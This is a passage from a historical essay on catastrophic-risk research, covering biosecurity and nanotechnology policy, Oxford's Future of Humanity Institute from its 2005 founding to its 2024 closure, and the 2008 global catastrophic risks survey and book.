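The government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004, but the board could only advise. Federal agencies did not have to screen the research they funded for these dangers until 2012, and private laboratories could mostly ignore the system. Critics had found much the same weakness in the Foresight Guidelines.

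### Did officials neglect the gravest risks?

Officials may have avoided the worst possibilities because these were embarrassing, and Drexler has long held a similar view. When Congress asked about replicators, the committee it asked wrote mainly about dust. Smalley thought talk of runaway machines would turn the public against his field, and a government that had promised a trillion-dollar market had reason to agree with him.

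The other reading is that officials rightly put evidence before speculation. Companies were selling nanoparticles, and mice exposed to them had become sick. No one had built a replicator, and most scientists in the field thought it was too early to say what such systems could do. The history of biosecurity supports this reading, because officials in that field were willing to consider catastrophic misuse. They acted within about three years of a worrying result, without waiting for anyone to make a weapon from it.

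The argument is hard to settle because the expected number of deaths depends on probabilities that nobody in 2006 had any basis for choosing. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was one chance in 100 that somebody could build a free replicator within 50 years, and one chance in 100 that it would then kill everyone. With 6.5 billion people alive, that comes to 650,000 expected deaths, or 13,000 a year, which is as bad as a serious industrial disease. If both chances were one in 1,000, the figure would be 130 a year.

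Research on nanoparticles could also achieve more. With a few million dollars, a toxicologist could find out whether nanotubes damage lungs, but an engineer could not have tested a safeguard on a machine that did not exist. This seems a good reason to spend nearly all the money on nanoparticles, but not to leave the other question unanswered. Congress had asked it, and the committee had already made a special effort to study whether molecular manufacturing was possible. A few pages on which experimental results should make people start worrying would have cost almost nothing. In biology, the mousepox result gave people such a warning, but only because scientists came across it by accident and chose to publish it.

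Officials occasionally considered the technologies together. In 2002 the National Science Foundation helped to publish a large report on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and the study of the mind, but it was about how they might together improve human performance. Freitas and Merkle record that the following year the foundation gave $1.3 million to a group at the University of South Carolina, Khushf's university. The researchers planned to study self-replication and the combination of nanotechnology, genetics and robotics, almost exactly what had frightened Joy. The grant was about a sixth of 1 per cent of the government's spending on nanotechnology that year.

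## The Future of Humanity Institute and the 2008 conference on global catastrophes

Officials had mostly studied dangerous technologies one at a time. In 2005 Nick Bostrom, then a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, founded the Future of Humanity Institute there to study them together, along with other large questions about the future. Oxford set up the institute for an initial three years, and it lasted nineteen.

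The institute's money came from James Martin, a futurist who gave Oxford $100 million in 2005 to found a school for research on the problems of the century. The Lifeboat Foundation called this the largest gift ever made to a British university by a former student. Sandberg (2024), one of the first people Bostrom hired, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Martin saw this as a "make or break century" and argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. Martin's school gave Bostrom's institute only £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little over £200,000 a year. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding then ended, though Sandberg counts another £1.2 million through one of its technology programmes by 2014.

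Anders Sandberg joined the institute in January 2006. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki, three more researchers followed that year. Rebecca Roache worked on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under uncertainty, and Nicholas Shackel on ethical theory. Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years, so perhaps someone else paid one of the four.

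### Enhancement and risk in the early work

Bostrom announced three lines of work when the institute opened: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about such large questions. In the first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, the Oxford researchers studied the ethics of enhancing memory, attention and other mental abilities. As late as 2011, the institute's most cited article was one by Bostrom and Sandberg on this subject.

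Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute's researchers published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. They also helped to start *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about rational thinking whose writers included Bostrom, Sandberg, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In May 2007 they held a workshop on copying a human brain into a computer, and that autumn Bostrom and Hillerbrand organised one on existential risk.

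By about 2010 the enhancement work was ending. Sandberg explains that its likely effect over the next few years had begun to look minor compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

The institute's staff spent much of their time on the benefits of technology before they turned mainly to its dangers, the order that Beard and Torres propose. But this was partly because of how the institute was funded. Sandberg quotes an online comment in which someone at the institute complained that, without enough private donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. Bostrom had published his paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before the institute opened. When he and the Serbian astrophysicist Milan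 Cirkovic edited a book on catastrophes, they thanked John Leslie for first interesting them in extreme risk "many years ago". Leslie had no transhumanist hopes, so this acknowledgement is better evidence of how Bostrom came to the subject than the titles of the projects he could get funded.

### The 2008 conference and its survey

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. In its announcement, the institute called the subject neglected and said it wanted to interest more academics in it. Joseph Cirincione spoke about nuclear war and William Napier about comets. Michelangelo Mangano spoke about the physics of colliders, shortly before CERN started its new collider.

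The participants also received an informal survey, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, wrote up in five pages. It asked for their best guess at the chance that each of eight kinds of disaster would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Danger | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction as a share of the billion-death figure |
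|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
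| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% | |

The last column is not from the survey, but it helps show what the participants feared. They thought a natural pandemic was as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but expected about 99 out of 100 such pandemics to leave survivors. If AI killed a billion people, they expected it to kill everyone. This is only a rough reading, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

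Some of the answers seem inconsistent. The median chance of extinction was higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined, although people mostly use weapons in wars. Some participants may have been thinking of terrorists. Or different people may have answered the two questions, since Sandberg and Bostrom left anyone who skipped a question out of the results for that question.

This omission matters because, as they point out, some people who left a question blank may have meant zero. Suppose ten people fill in the survey. Six put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and four leave the question blank because they think the event is impossible. The median of the six answers is 5 per cent, but if the blanks count as zeros, it falls to 1.5 per cent.

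Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They thought optimism or pessimism had probably affected the answers, along with two known biases. People tend to judge something as more likely if they can easily think of examples, and these participants were at a conference about disasters. People also tend to give a higher total probability when someone lists the separate ways a thing could happen. The survey named nanotechnology twice but had no question about climate change, asteroids or totalitarian government, which several participants wrote in themselves.

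The figure of 19 per cent can't be calculated from the medians for the eight dangers. If three people each give a different danger a 30 per cent chance and the other two dangers no chance, the median for every danger is zero, yet all three people put the total at 30 per cent. The eight medians would combine to about 16 per cent if the dangers were independent and did not overlap, but the difference of about 3 percentage points doesn't show how much the participants allowed for everything else.

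Sandberg and Bostrom also do not say how many people answered. The respondents were mostly academics interested in such dangers, and probably not typical even of experts. People with other concerns would have given a very different list. In 2005, for example, when the insurer Swiss Re asked executives of multinational companies what most threatened their businesses, they ranked computer problems first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth.

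The survey is therefore best read as a record of what people in a new field feared in 2008. They still ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI, for instance, although nobody had built a replicator. The survey is weak evidence that the chance of extinction is 19 per cent rather than 2 or 40.

The participants disagreed about what to do. Several wanted fewer nuclear weapons, and many wanted better defences against the misuse of biotechnology. Some proposed that governments avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people had them first. Bill Joy had taken roughly the first of these two positions in 2000, and his critics had taken the second.

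### Natural, unintended and hostile

The conference opened with the launch of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). They loosely define a global catastrophic risk as anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people would not count, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million or did $10 trillion of damage would, even if one region escaped. They leave the cases in between vague. (Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, turned the upper figures into a threshold.) Existential risks are the worst of these risks. By the book's definition, there have been many global catastrophes, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

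After eight chapters of background, the book sorts its dangers into three parts.

| Part | Dangers with a chapter |
|---|---|
| Risks from nature | Super-volcanoes; comets and asteroids; exploding stars, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change; plagues; artificial intelligence; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarian government |

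Bostrom and Cirkovic say they chose these categories "for convenience only". Natural and human causes are hard to separate. An earthquake would do little harm if everyone lived in tents or kept away from fault lines, and wind and rain affect how many people die from a nuclear attack. A danger can also change category over time. Drought once caused most famines, but modern ones tend to result from war, failed markets and social breakdown. The chapter on plagues is also hard to classify. The editors put it among the unintended consequences, though it covers both the Black Death and man-made viruses.

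They also asked whether such different dangers belonged in one book, or whether the book was as unfocused as a volume on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. They answered in part that the dangers share causes and effects. Asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear wars would all fill the air with soot and dust and change the climate, and many disasters would do much of their damage by disrupting society. People who study such dangers also make similar mistakes, and Yudkowsky described some of these in one of his two chapters.

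The practical reason for studying the dangers together is more convincing. Attention and money are limited, so somebody has to compare the dangers. People who consider only one may spend too much on whichever is in the news, or adopt a precaution that makes another danger worse. Suppose a policy cuts one risk from 4 per cent to 2 per cent but raises another from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Specialists in the first risk would call it a success, although the total risk has gone up.

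Bostrom and Cirkovic admitted that the book gave more space to small, well-studied dangers than to some large and speculative ones. They defended including the speculative ones on the grounds that researchers who studied only the dangers they could measure would ignore many of the largest. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters, for example, but nobody has similar data for an attack with an engineered disease.

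### Tracing a danger from cause to catastrophe

Most chapters in the last three parts take one kind of danger, explain how it could lead to a catastrophe and look for ways to prevent it. In their chapter on biotechnology, for example, Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba describe ways to intervene at almost every stage of a biological attack. Before an attack, scientists and officials can oversee risky research and control the technology for making DNA from scratch. Afterwards, doctors can detect the disease through surveillance, health services can contain it, and researchers can develop vaccines and drugs. Nouri and Chyba also discuss how the spread of biotechnology might improve security by giving more people the means to respond.

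Invented figures show why this method is attractive. Suppose that in a given decade there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes a dangerous virus. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that they release it, then a 50 per cent chance that nobody detects it early, and then a 20 per cent chance that containment fails. The chance of a catastrophe is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

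Halving any one of these four chances halves the risk, whatever the other three are, so people can use the method even when they don't know the probabilities. It also means a health service can make people safer without knowing anything about terrorists. Halving all four chances cuts the risk to 1 in 3,200.

### Disasters with many causes

Beard and Torres call this the "etiological approach", after the medical term for the study of causes, and trace it back through Bostrom and Leslie to the scientists who warned about nuclear winter. They object that it works only if a few causal paths lead to the disaster and each is simple enough to model. They also think people have a poor record of engineering specific solutions to complex problems.

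Tracing each danger separately can miss catastrophes that happen only when two dangers coincide. Suppose that in one year out of twenty a volcanic eruption ruins harvests in half the world, but people survive because the other half exports food, and that in one year out of twenty a pandemic stops most trade, but people survive because they have enough food at home. Neither ends in catastrophe by itself. But if the two are independent, they coincide in one year out of 400, and the chance that this happens at least once in a century is 22 per cent. If hunger makes pandemics twice as likely, the chance rises to 39 per cent.

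Researchers who share this concern study the hazard itself, such as an eruption or a virus, along with how exposed and how vulnerable people are to it. Seth Baum, who reviewed the book in 2009, later took this approach with the earth scientist Itsuki Handoh. In a 2014 paper, they asked how much change in the planet's systems humanity could absorb before crossing a threshold into lasting harm.

Bostrom and Cirkovic had anticipated part of this objection. They gave the links between dangers as a reason for studying them together, and their remark about earthquakes and tents concerns vulnerability. Their background chapters include one by the engineer Yacov Haimes on systems in which one failure can cause others, and Hanson wrote a chapter on how societies collapse. Some respondents to the 2008 survey wanted governments to build general resilience and prepare for categories of disaster instead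 of individual disasters.

People can also stop a disaster that has several causes. In the example of the eruption and the pandemic, a year's stored food would prevent the catastrophe. But nobody would see the need for it by studying only volcanoes or only viruses, so the objection still applies to a book that gives nearly every danger its own chapter and specialist. It applies least to asteroids, because a single object has to hit the Earth and astronomers can look for it. Beard and Torres themselves regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right.

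### Two smaller organisations

Transhumanists had a part in the Lifeboat Foundation as well as in Oxford's institute. The foundation gives an annual award to a scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged people to act on them. In October 2007 it chose James Martin for the Oxford institute's work on catastrophes and future technologies. The foundation's website still carries the announcement, along with Max More's Extropian Principles of 1992.

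Bostrom and James Hughes had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004, a year before Bostrom founded his institute at Oxford. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Hughes warned that people who think about the end of the world easily fall into old religious habits. They may expect paradise or doom, wait for a saviour, or decide that nothing they do will matter. Such beliefs can move people to useful action, but he thought they often lead to withdrawal from society. His warning covered prophets of disaster and believers in the singularity, so it was partly directed at his own movement.

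Neither organisation belonged to a university, which made academic respect harder to win but also meant that no faculty could close them. Both have outlasted the institute at Oxford.

### The closure of the Oxford institute

The institute had become much larger by then. After the success of *Superintelligence*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg says the donation behind the second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, who put desks wherever there was room.

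From 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, and many of the researchers left. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent organisation in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg writes more bluntly of a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He thinks the institute worked too quickly and flexibly for the slow rules around it. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, getting the money into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails. One administrator made that amount of work a unit and called it the Oxford.

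These accounts come from people who lost their institute, and Sandberg himself says that his history is not unbiased. The closing statement gives no reason for the faculty's decisions, and the faculty may have had reasons unrelated to paperwork. Much of the institute's later work was on AI policy and biosecurity, which a philosophy faculty would not normally oversee. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* attributes the closure partly to a 2023 controversy about Bostrom. The controversy may have affected the decision about contracts later that year, but it cannot explain the freeze, which began three years earlier.
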